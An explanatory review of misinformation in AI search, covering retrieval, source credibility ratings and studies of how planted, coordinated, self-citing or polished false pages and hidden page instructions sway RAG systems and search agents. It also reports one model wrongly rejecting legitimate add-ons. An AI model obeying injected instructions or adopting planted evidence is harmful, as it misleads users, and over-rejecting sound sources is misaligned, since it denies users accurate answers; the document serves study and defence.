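# Misinformation detection in AI search and retrieval: methods, measured results and what they mean for historical fact

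## How AI search systems find text and write answers

Misinformation detection in AI search aims to keep false claims in documents out of the answers. An AI search system retrieves documents relevant to a question and has a language model write a reply from them, usually with links to the pages. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The version most people have seen is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results, which Google says reach more than two billion users. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries from the United States in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

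Older search engines returned a ranked list of pages, and readers chose which to open and which to believe. An AI search system makes much of that choice before the reader sees anything, so it can state as fact a false claim from a page that a careful reader would have skipped. Researchers have built checks against this at nearly every step between question and answer, and the step where a check runs determines what it can catch.

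### Finding the passages

Before anyone asks a question, a crawler collects pages, software cuts them into passages, and an index stores the passages in a form that a computer can search quickly. According to Google's guide for website owners, a page must be in the ordinary search index to appear in Google's AI features.

Cutting pages into short snippets can make sources seem to contradict one another when they don't. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, ran the query "When did Toyota first come?" through Google Search and got snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the dates belonged to different events in the company's history, such as the founding of separate divisions and the first car releases. The researchers therefore took the most relevant stretch of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) from each full page.

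When a question comes in, the retriever looks for candidates. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, divides retrievers into two families. Keyword or "sparse" retrieval matches words. BM25, the usual formula, credits a passage for each query word it contains, gives more credit for rare words than for common ones, and corrects for length. Embedding or "dense" retrieval matches meaning. A neural network, the encoder, turns the question into a list of numbers (a vector) and does the same for every passage, and passages with similar meanings end up with vectors that point in similar directions. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) uses the common measure of closeness, cosine similarity, which for a question vector **q** and a passage vector **d** is

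$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their direction affects the score. With **q** = (3, 4) and **d** = (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means, roughly, that the texts are mostly unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

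Keyword search and embedding search each miss things that the other finds. A keyword search for "dam burst" misses a document that says only "breach of the embankment", while an embedding search can fail to distinguish an exact name or date from similar ones. Many systems therefore run both. Google Cloud's *Your RAGs powered by Google Search technology, part 2* describes a commercial product that merges keyword and embedding results and then ranks them again.

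Reranking is a separate second step for reasons of speed. A dense retriever encodes the question and each passage separately, so the system can store the passage vectors in the index beforehand and compare the question with millions of them at once. A reranker takes the question and one passage together as a single input. This gives a more accurate match but is far slower, so the system reranks only the shortlist. It then passes the top few passages to the language model.

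### Writing the answer

The system now assembles a prompt out of instructions, the question and the chosen passages. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of RAG security, put the whole process in two lines:

$$R(q,\mathcal{D})=\mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right),\qquad y=F(q,R(q,\mathcal{D}),P)$$

Here *q* is the question, 𝒟 the collection of *N* documents, *E* the encoder and *σ* the similarity function. *R* is the set of the *k* highest-scoring documents. The generator *F*, a language model, produces the answer *y* from the question, those documents and the instructions *P*. Neither formula includes a term for whether a document is true.

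An answer can mix retrieved text with parametric knowledge, which is what the model retains from training. Citations are meant to show readers where each statement came from. An answer is grounded when the cited text supports it, whether or not that text is true. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews they collected into 98,020 single claims, compared each with the pages cited for it, and found 11.0% unsupported. Cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. For the other 7% or so, the researchers' software found nothing on the point in the page text it could retrieve. Some of these claims may be supported by text that the pages display but the software could not recover.

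Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same query, although Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes the information in Overviews as "backed up by top web results". Part of the explanation may be what Google calls query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries and searches for all of them. For a question about a weedy lawn, the extra queries might cover herbicides and prevention, and a page that ranks high for one of those may not rank high for the original. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to check important information in more than one place.

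### Search agents

The process described so far runs once per question, but a search agent repeats it. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes out what information is still missing, issues a query and receives passages, repeating these steps until it judges the evidence sufficient to answer. OpenAI offers developers both a quick mode, in which the model passes along the results of one search without planning, and an agentic mode, in which the model analyses results and decides whether to keep searching. Anthropic built its research tool with a lead agent that assigns parts of a question to subagents, each of which runs its own searches.

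Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, reduce the agent's choices to two moves. "Select" takes the next unread document from a list the agent already has. "Spawn" creates a new list, for example by rewording the query. A one-shot system spawns once and then only selects. In their experiments, both the underlying retrieval method and the policy for choosing moves materially affected how many relevant documents the agent found.

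An agent's extra steps can help it catch false documents or lead it to more of them. If it finds two incompatible accounts, it can look for a court record. But it can also take its next query from the wording of a false page and retrieve more copies of the same story. Each new query goes through similarity search again, with the same weakness.

### Relevance is not truth

Dense retrievers can score false passages as highly as true ones because of how they are trained. Developers give the retriever many questions, each with a passage that answers it and others that do not, and adjust the encoder until the matching pairs score high and the rest score low. The encoder learns to recognise text with a similar subject and meaning. A false account of an event covers the same subject as a true one, often in nearly the same words, and the training does not teach the encoder to score it lower.

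In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) compared 12 retrievers and rerankers with the general language models they were built from, using four-way multiple-choice questions. One option was true, and each of the others changed a small fact, such as replacing "Telegraph Bill" with "Wireless Bill". The general models typically chose correctly 60–70% of the time and the retrievers 25–35%. Random guessing would score 25%.

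The researchers then enlarged the pool for the best retriever from four options to a thousand by adding statements from other questions. Its accuracy fell only from 33.3% to 26.6%, which suggests that it could mostly find the right topic but not the right fact. They also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reword the true options to keep their meaning but remove their resemblance to the question. One retriever and one reranker then got only about 30% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. This is a hard test, since false pages on the open web usually differ from true ones by more than a word. But it isolates the ability to distinguish true statements from similar false ones, and the systems scored too low on this to be of much use.

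Similarity scoring can also favour a bad page in other ways. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that dense retrievers prefer short documents, early matches and literal repetition of the query over passages that contain the evidence. Pages that repeat a question in the first line and then answer it wrongly are common on the web. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) showed that strings with no coherent meaning frequently outscored the best relevant passage across seven datasets and five retrievers, though these strings were made in a laboratory and any reader would spot one.

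### An invented example: the Orlav dam

Suppose someone asks an AI search tool what happened at the Orlav dam in 1957. The tool's index holds five passages on the subject. The dam, the event, the documents and all the numbers are invented.

| Passage | Kind of document | Similarity | Account of 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peer-reviewed history | 0.78 | The dam failed and killed hundreds |
| B | Digitised inquest record | 0.70 | The dam failed and killed hundreds |
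| C | Blog | 0.90 | Controlled release, no deaths |
| D | User post copying C | 0.88 | Controlled release, no deaths |
| E | AI-written page copying C | 0.86 | Controlled release, no deaths |

In the example, the dam did fail, and A and B are right. The scores are plausible because a blogger's wording is closer than a 1957 inquest clerk's to what people type into a search box.

If the system ranks passages by similarity alone and passes the top three to the model, the model receives C, D and E. The three agree, but the model has no sign that they share one origin, and it receives nothing from the history or the inquest. An answer that the operators released water on purpose and nobody died would be false but fully grounded, with three citations that all support it.

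### False statements and conflicting sources

Several terms could describe what is wrong with passage C, and they differ by intent. An error is a false statement made by mistake. Misinformation is false or misleading information in circulation, whatever the motive of those who spread it. Disinformation is false information spread to deceive. The blogger might have misread an old newspaper or might want to clear the dam's operators of blame, and C could read the same either way. Research on retrieval therefore mostly sorts documents by whether they are false and leaves motive aside. For example, Cattan and colleagues count as misinformation a page that gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of a television season that began on 4 April and ended on 30 May, which looks like a simple mistake.

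A system can detect disagreement, but it rarely has a label that marks a document as false. Disagreement has several causes, which call for different responses. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024), by Xu, Qi and colleagues, separates conflict among retrieved documents from conflict between a document and the model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training. In the Orlav index, documents A and C conflict with each other. If the model had learned about the disaster in training and then received only C, D and E, the conflict would be between its parametric knowledge and those documents.

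When a retrieved document contradicts what a model learned in training (its parametric knowledge), either may be wrong. Retrieval exists largely to correct outdated training data, so a model that always trusted its training would fail on recent events. Current models strongly favor the document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a single contradicting document 97.6–99.1% of the time. When the models had first committed to their own answer, they followed the document less often, and least often on well-known facts. Committing first would therefore give little protection to facts about an obscure event, such as a disaster in a little-known valley.

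Retrieved documents can disagree without any of them being false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question of when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. Both are correct, so a good answer includes both and explains that they belong to different people. A third document gives 1998, which is false and should be left out. A system will therefore answer poorly if it always picks one date or if it repeats every date it finds.

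Cattan and colleagues had annotators sort the search results for 458 queries by the kind of disagreement they contained. In 297 cases the sources differed in some way: 115 sets of results complemented one another, 115 held conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 mixed old and new information, and 5 contained misinformation. The 5 cases can't be used to estimate how common false pages are, because the researchers chose queries from datasets known for disagreement and looked only at Google's top results, where the ranking has already pushed down much poor material.

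Their rules for a good response matter more for history than the counts do. When information is out of date, the answer should follow the newer source. Where opinions conflict, including on questions where historians have reached no consensus, it should summarise the sides neutrally. For misinformation, it should disregard the false source. The answer therefore depends on how the system classifies the conflict. If a system files the Orlav documents under conflicting opinions, its answer will state that accounts differ on whether anyone died, giving a blog the same weight as an inquest.

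### Where a check can go

Developers can intervene at each step from index to answer. They can rate sources in advance, so that a peer-reviewed history starts with a higher rating than an anonymous blog. They can use those ratings in the ranking, which might lift A and B into the top three. Without changing the ranking, they can give the model a credibility score with each passage, or change how much weight the passage gets inside the model. Software can compare the retrieved documents with one another, which in the Orlav case might reveal that D and E repeat C and are not independent sources. A separate check can test the finished answer, with its claim of no deaths, against the inquest record or published fact-checks.

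These checks catch different failures, and a good result at one step does not guarantee a good result at the next. Xu and colleagues found that the domains cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the ordinary first-page results beside them, but that a source's credibility was largely independent of how accurately the Overview reported it. Even if a perfect source rating led the model to the Orlav inquest, the answer could still give the wrong death toll.

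## How often one false document changes the answer

To measure the damage a false document does, researchers give a system the same questions twice, once with ordinary documents and once with a false one added, and compare the answers. What the result means depends on how the false document gets in. If researchers add it to a large collection, it does harm only when the retriever finds it. If they place it in the search results or hand it straight to the model, the experiment shows how the model treats a false document but not how often it would meet one. On the open web both matter:

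$$P(\text{false answer})\approx P(\text{false document reaches the model})\times P(\text{model adopts it}\mid\text{it arrives})$$

As an invented example, if a false page reached the model on 5% of questions and the model repeated its claim half the time, 2.5% of all answers would be false because of such pages. Most experiments measure only how often the model repeats a false claim it has been given, while audits of public products measure something closer to the overall share of false answers.

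In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write one fake document for each of about 3,000 questions, half on general knowledge and half on COVID-19 news. They mixed the fakes into collections of 21 million and 3.3 million passages, where the fakes made up about 0.1% or less. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell by 14–54% in systems with embedding search and by 20–87% in systems with keyword search. In the worst case, it fell from 28.2% to 3.5%.

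The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to write a background document for each question, and its unintended errors reduced the best system's exact matches by 5% on general knowledge questions and 15% on news questions. These systems searched only once and used language models from 2022 or earlier. Later experiments test agents that can keep searching.

### Questions no model can answer from memory

If a model reads a page saying that the Second World War ended in 1947 and still answers 1945, it may have compared the page with others, or it may have learned the right date in training. Either is enough for famous facts. Only comparison can help with an event like the Orlav disaster, which few texts would mention, so an experiment on famous facts would understate the risk of a wrong answer about such an event.

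Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, used invented facts so that models could not rely on memory. They had GPT-5 generate four small webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites in total, about laws, companies and court cases that do not exist. By design, 43% of the sites had low credibility. A model can sometimes guess even an invented answer, so they asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and dropped those it got right at least twice, which left 587 questions.

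Six OpenAI models answered each question ten times in each condition. The models could search repeatedly, open any article in full and use up to 100 rounds of tools. The prompt warned them that articles might contain errors or fabrications and advised them to compare sources. The only change in the false condition was that an article contradicting the correct answer appeared at the top of the first search results. Every true article stayed available.

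| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two models could answer almost nothing even with ordinary results, so we can't use their scores to measure the effect of false documents. The other four models' scores fell by between 23 and 47 percentage points.

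One question was about the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law. At least four true articles, on different kinds of site, gave $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist and called the lower figure a common error. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with a stated confidence of 90%. Reading more would have helped GPT-4o, but in some runs GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the wrong figure.

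The contradiction between sources prompted almost no extra searching. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence also stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so users could not have relied on it to tell wrong answers from right ones.

People using the same search tool scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, so the questions could still be answered with the false article present. The sample was only 50 questions from one of the four worlds, and Shah and Ozgur present it as a check that the questions are answerable, not as a general comparison of people with models.

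Shah and Ozgur call their result a lower bound on vulnerability. Their test is also severe, because it paired every question with a false article written to contradict its answer, and few questions on the real web have one. Newer models also seem vulnerable. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a single misleading document lowered the scores of four more recent models by 66.0–87.7 points.

### Questions the model may already know

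Memory could help models judge political claims, because newspapers and fact-checkers have covered such claims for years. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called RAGuard from 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, with true-or-false verdicts based on those of PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. They also gathered 16,331 Reddit posts on the same subjects as the collection to search. Eight models judged the claims first from memory and then with retrieved posts.

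All eight models were less accurate with retrieval. With one retrieved post, their accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 4.8 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate from memory, went from 74.5% to 70.1% with one post and 68.6% with five. These losses are much smaller than those in the invented webs, partly because the system often retrieved no misleading posts. It retrieved at least one for 21.3% of claims when it returned one post, and for 44.8% when it returned five. When the researchers supplied only misleading posts, every model scored between 26.9% and 46.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

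That last result follows partly from the experiment's design. Zeng and colleagues labelled a post misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so the posts in this group had already misled one model. But GPT-4o, which is closely related to GPT-4, scored highest of the eight models on these posts, so GPT-4's own mistakes can't be the whole explanation. A bigger limit is that the collection contained only Reddit posts, nearly three-quarters of them uninformative, whereas a real search tool would often find the PolitiFact article itself. The experiment supports the claim that bad evidence can be worse than none, but not that searching generally makes models less accurate.

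Comparing a model's answers with and without documents also mixes the effects of distraction and falsehood. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) separated them. Of 100 questions about common misconceptions, it kept the 74 that GPT-4o answered correctly from memory. GPT-4o then answered those 74 again, this time given three passages, some or all of them false.

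| False passages out of three | Known answers that GPT-4o now got wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 of 74 |
| 1 | 31 of 74 |
| 2 | 34 of 74 |
| 3 | 42 of 74 |

One false passage among three added only three wrong answers. The 28 in the first row is surprising because all three passages came from Wikipedia. An automatic search picked them, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some were incomplete or slightly off topic. The numbers are rough, since there were only 74 questions and the answers were graded by hand. Still, some of the loss in RAGuard probably comes from irrelevant posts rather than misleading ones.

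Accurate documents can also change the answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, altered benchmark questions enough to change their answers, then added accurate documents that answered the altered versions. Search agents gave some of these answers to the original questions. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over 12 pairings of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 points in the worst. For the Orlav dam, the equivalent would be a correct report of a harmless release of water in 1956, which would pass a check that only tested whether the document was true.

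True documents can also protect an answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested how models answered common health questions when given documents that expert assessors labelled helpful or harmful, and others that a language model wrote to mislead. The documents written to mislead caused many answers to depart from established medical ones, but accuracy held up when helpful documents were also present. The models resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 better than falsehoods about other health topics, which the researchers attributed to safety training added after the main training.

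This seems to conflict with the invented webs, where the models went wrong even though true articles were available. Two differences could explain it. Amirshahi and colleagues put the helpful documents in the prompt, while an agent has to open them. Medical training data also mostly agrees with the helpful documents, so the model's training favors them, whereas nothing in its training supports either figure for the penalty under an invented law. GPT-5's wrong answers after reading true articles suggest that the second difference matters. If so, putting the peer-reviewed history and the inquest record in the prompt would help with the Orlav question, but it might not be enough.

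### Why some models resist

Models of the same period can differ widely in how vulnerable they are to manipulated pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through a test called SearchGEO. The success rate of manipulated pages ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The test uses 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each, the researchers chose a brand that a manipulator might want to promote and replaced one to three of the ten search results with pages supporting it. The manipulation succeeds only if the model's final answer recommends that brand. Retrieving the page or mentioning the brand with a warning doesn't count. Each model went through 308 cases, of which 44 had unaltered search results, so the success rates are based on the other 264.

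The overall rate averages six kinds of manipulation, and they worked very unequally:

| Kind of manipulation | Average of 13 models | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in a page | 2.4% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Misleading search snippet | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 11.4% | 27.3% |
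| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 9.1% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 31.8% | 65.9% |
| All 264 cases | 13.4% | 9.1% | 31.4% |

Hidden text had no effect on most models. Nearly all the changed answers came from pages that looked like good evidence. Because half the cases involve tricks that almost never work, the overall rate understates how often a convincing false page changes a model's answer.

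Chen and colleagues also scored how far each answer moved towards the promoted claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. When three pages cited one another and the model still did not recommend the brand, 15.0% of the answers moved by at least 0.3. Simple success rates do not capture this movement. An answer about Orlav, for example, might say "the death toll is disputed" when the records show hundreds of deaths.

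The three most resistant models used different approaches, and more searching did not bring more resistance among them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some pages as looking coordinated and answered from the rest, after 2.3 searches on average. The pages misled GPT-5.4-mini in only 0.8% of cases. It searched 1.4 times on average, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched the most, 4.9 times on average, and the pages misled it in 9.1% of cases.

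Within the same model family, cheaper versions did worse. The pages misled GPT-5.4-nano in 6.4% of cases and the larger GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8%. They misled DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 20.1% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 9.1%. People using a free or low-cost search tool may therefore get less protection without knowing it.

A score of 0.0% also doesn't mean that a model is right. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models which add-ons to install for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini gave sound answers in all ten, but when the researchers added pages promoting an invented add-on, it recommended installing it in all ten. The test covered only two models and one unusual subject, but a model that rejects whatever looks suspicious could also reject a true account of a little-known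 event.

The newest models in the main comparison date from spring 2026, so the ranking may already be out of date. GPT-5.4-mini also graded the answers. When the researchers regraded a sample with Claude Opus 4.7, the grades matched perfectly, so grading bias is less of a concern.

### Position, number and polish

Shah and Ozgur suspect that their models trusted the false article because it came first, but they tested no other position. When Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, moving the manipulated pages from the top to the middle or bottom of the ten results made no significant difference.

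In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which search in many steps and then write a long report. They set 100 research tasks and counted how many reports endorsed a particular false conclusion. Across six combinations of agent software and model, the rate was 66.2% with the false documents at the front of the search results and 64.5% with them at the back. Again, a page's position within a short list of results seems to matter little.

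The timing of the false document matters far more. Reports adopted its conclusion 40.5% of the time when it was there before the research began, and 85.5% of the time when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. Zhu and colleagues think this is because later findings have time to displace an early falsehood. An agent's last search before writing is therefore riskier than any earlier one.

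The experiments disagree about how much additional false documents matter. In Zhu and colleagues' main test, one false document raised adoption from 0% to 54.7%, and five raised it only to 58.3%. Chen and colleagues found that the success rate with Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three, as long as the sources appeared distinct. Repeating one source changed little. When Zhu and colleagues tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial product, adoption rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. The two systems most affected by the number of documents were both Google's, so this may be a trait of Gemini models and not a general rule. Such a model could count the post and the AI-written page that copy the Orlav blog as two more sources, if they reworded it enough to look independent.

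Polishing the false evidence has a clearer effect. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MISBELIEF, a dataset of 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, each paired with fabricated evidence. Models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). First drafts of the evidence had almost no effect. On the hardest claims, GPT-5's average rating fell slightly, from 1.94 without evidence to 1.72 with it. When other models criticised and rewrote the evidence, GPT-5's rating rose to 3.57 after one round and 3.91 after three.

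The refined evidence raised belief scores by an average of 93.0% across all the models, which is the rise in the rating, not the share of claims that models came to believe. On the hardest claims, for instance, Qwen2.5-32B's score rose about 94%, from 1.90 to 3.69, or from disbelief to leaning towards belief. On the easiest claims, which openly contradicted known facts, no model's average went above 3.2. A single refined piece of evidence raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%.

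Step-by-step reasoning made the results worse. Qwen-turbo rated the hardest claims 4.05 with its reasoning mode on and 3.36 with it off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they receive and mainly check whether the argument is coherent, so good fabricated evidence passes the check.

The models in this experiment could not search for other sources and were given nothing that contradicted the evidence. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, so people might have done no better under the same conditions. The experiment tests how persuasive a false document can be when the model is given nothing else, which is close to the Orlav case where the prompt contains only the blog and its copies.

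In Zhu and colleagues' test, the apparent source of the false document also mattered. Reports adopted its conclusion 61.0% of the time when it resembled a research paper and 37.5% when it resembled a social media post. Among papers, the rate was 61.0% when the institution seemed prestigious and 46.2% when it seemed obscure. A model is usually right to give scholarly sources more weight, but doing so would also make it more likely to accept a false history formatted like a journal article.

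The effect of polish seems at odds with the 2023 experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which crude repetition of the false answer did the most harm. Some of the difference arises because repetitive text is easy for a retriever to match. The task may account for more, since Pan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to answer a question from the passages, while Wan and colleagues asked it how credible a claim was. Better models can't be the whole explanation, because Wan and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, and the unrefined drafts didn't raise its belief in the hardest claims either.

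Zhu and colleagues found a similar result. They had five models with search access check each false document, and kept it only if all five classified it as misleading. Three of those models then ran the research agents, whose reports endorsed the false conclusions in more than half of cases, even though the same models had rejected the documents when asked to check them.

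## Rating sources and ranking results by the ratings

A model that can spot a bad document may still rely on it, so developers can also decide in advance how far to trust each source and give it a number, called a credibility score. Some scores come from organisations that rate websites by hand, some from developers who give every source of one type the same value, and some from language models.

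### Ratings by human experts

Much of the research relies on site ratings from two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains how researchers use both. NewsGuard scores a site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A score below 60 marks the site as unreliable. MBFC scores factual reporting on a ten-point scale, with higher scores being worse, and rates a site "low" or "very low" if it scores 7 or more.

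NewsGuard reports in *News Reliability Ratings* that it covers more than 35,000 sources, including the publishers behind at least 95% of online engagement with news. The 95% figure concerns only news. A system that answers historical questions will often meet other kinds of documents, such as a journal article or an archive's scan of a 1957 inquest, that neither organisation has rated.

The raters mostly agree about which sites are better than others. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings covering between 60 and 8,178 sites each. The correlations between pairs of sets ran from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The researchers then merged the sets into one list of 11,520 sites, using statistical estimates where a rater had not scored a site. Science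 Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, has built a similar merged list called *Consensus Credibility Scores*. It includes only raters with an explicit commitment to non-partisanship, whose lists range from 13 to 11,519 sites.

Raters agree on the order of sites but not on where to draw the line between good and bad. Lin and colleagues converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied NewsGuard's cut-off of 0.60 to each set. The cut-off excluded 80% of the sites rated by a group of professional fact-checkers and 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media. The difference is partly because the two chose different sites to rate. Fox News scored 0.57 with NewsGuard and 0.61 with Ad Fontes Media, so the cut-off would exclude it under NewsGuard's ratings but not under Ad Fontes Media's. Some disagreements are much larger. Common Dreams, a progressive American site, got 0.75 from MBFC and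 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

Merging the lists dilutes the quirks of any one rater, but a bias that all the raters share remains in the merged score. A comparison with public opinion gives one possible sign of such a bias. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared MBFC's ratings of 27 American outlets with a survey of public trust in them. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats, 0.77 for Independents and −0.47 for Republicans, though the last figure was not statistically significant. A search tool using these ratings would rank sources in an order that many Republicans would dispute, but the comparison doesn't show who is right about the outlets.

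A more basic limit is that a rating covers a whole site and can't show whether a particular page is accurate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that low-quality sites often republish accurate reports from agencies such as the Associated Press. Sites with good ratings also publish false claims. In 2025 NewsGuard reported that The Telegraph, which it scores 75, and the Australian site News.com.au, which it scores 100, had both repeated a false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The claim spread widely in search results, and chatbots then presented it as fact. NewsGuard sells these ratings, which makes its report of a case where they failed more believable.

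### Ratings by language models

Language models can rate any site at almost no cost, which would solve the problem of coverage if the ratings were good. For *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to score each site from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they did not know it. The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which compares the order in which two raters place the sites. The models agreed closely with one another, at 0.79 on average, but only moderately with human experts, at 0.50.

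Averaging the scores of several models cannot remove the errors that the models share. The scores are probably similar because companies train their models on similar text.

Only 40.9% of the sites received a score from all nine models. Larger models more often declined to rate sites, especially unpopular ones, but made fewer mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. All the models favoured liberal outlets by default, and when the researchers told a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, its ratings shifted towards outlets on that side.

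Giving the models a page to read helped less than one might expect. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed six models the homepages of 2,286 news sites and compared their verdicts with NewsGuard's. The models recognised 85–97% of the sites NewsGuard rated unreliable, but they judged reliable sites too harshly. The two worst, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, called 32% and 35% of the reliable sites unreliable. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with centrist or left-leaning ones.

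The researchers also repeated the test with the web address alone. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of sites of a given kind that a model finds with how often it is right when it names one. A perfect score is 1. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Much of each rating therefore seems to come from what the model learned in training about the site's reputation, and training data contains little about obscure sites.

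When Loru and colleagues asked the models for the keywords behind each verdict, "genocide", "vaccines" and the names of American politicians appeared far more often for sites the models called unreliable. General summaries of the two groups of sites overlapped heavily, so the researchers attribute the difference to how sites present a subject, not to the subject itself. The result still matters for history because a site that documents a genocide uses the word as often as one that denies it, and a model that relies on such cues could mark down both. The experiment covered only news sites and did not test this.

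Wenzel Neves and colleagues found much closer agreement with experts. Their three models' credibility ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.80–0.93, compared with the average of 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found. However, their sample had only 47 American and German outlets, chosen to include low, medium and high ratings, and they averaged each model's answers over many repeated prompts. Both choices tend to raise a correlation. The researchers also conclude that two of the three models were exposed to the expert ratings in training, which may have raised the correlations further. One of the three, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, named MBFC or another rating source in 1.8% of its explanations. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between MBFC's scores and a model's trust in news brands, but it covered only eight brands, so the true figure could lie between 0.26 and 1.00.

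A model that learned MBFC's ratings in training can repeat them for sites that MBFC has rated, but a developer could look up those ratings instead.

### Where the ratings help a fact-checking system

A developer who has source ratings must still choose where to use them. Ge, Wu and colleagues compared three places in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025. They took 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had settled, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. For 611 claims, GPT-4 found that some of the pages supported the claim and others refuted it. These claims became a test set called CONFACT, in which language models had to decide from the conflicting pages whether each claim was true.

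The researchers took background on each source from MBFC and tried it at three steps. The first was to delete documents from low-rated sources before ranking. The second was to rank each paragraph by a sum of relevance and credibility:

$$s = s_{\text{rel}} + \beta\, s_{\text{cred}}$$

*β* sets the weight given to credibility. The third approach left the ranking unchanged and placed a written description of the source beside each paragraph when the model answered.

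| Use of source ratings | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Llama 3.1: F1 | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 66.1 | 77.6% | 70.8 |
| Delete low-rated sources | 71.5% | 66.3 | 77.7% | 71.0 |
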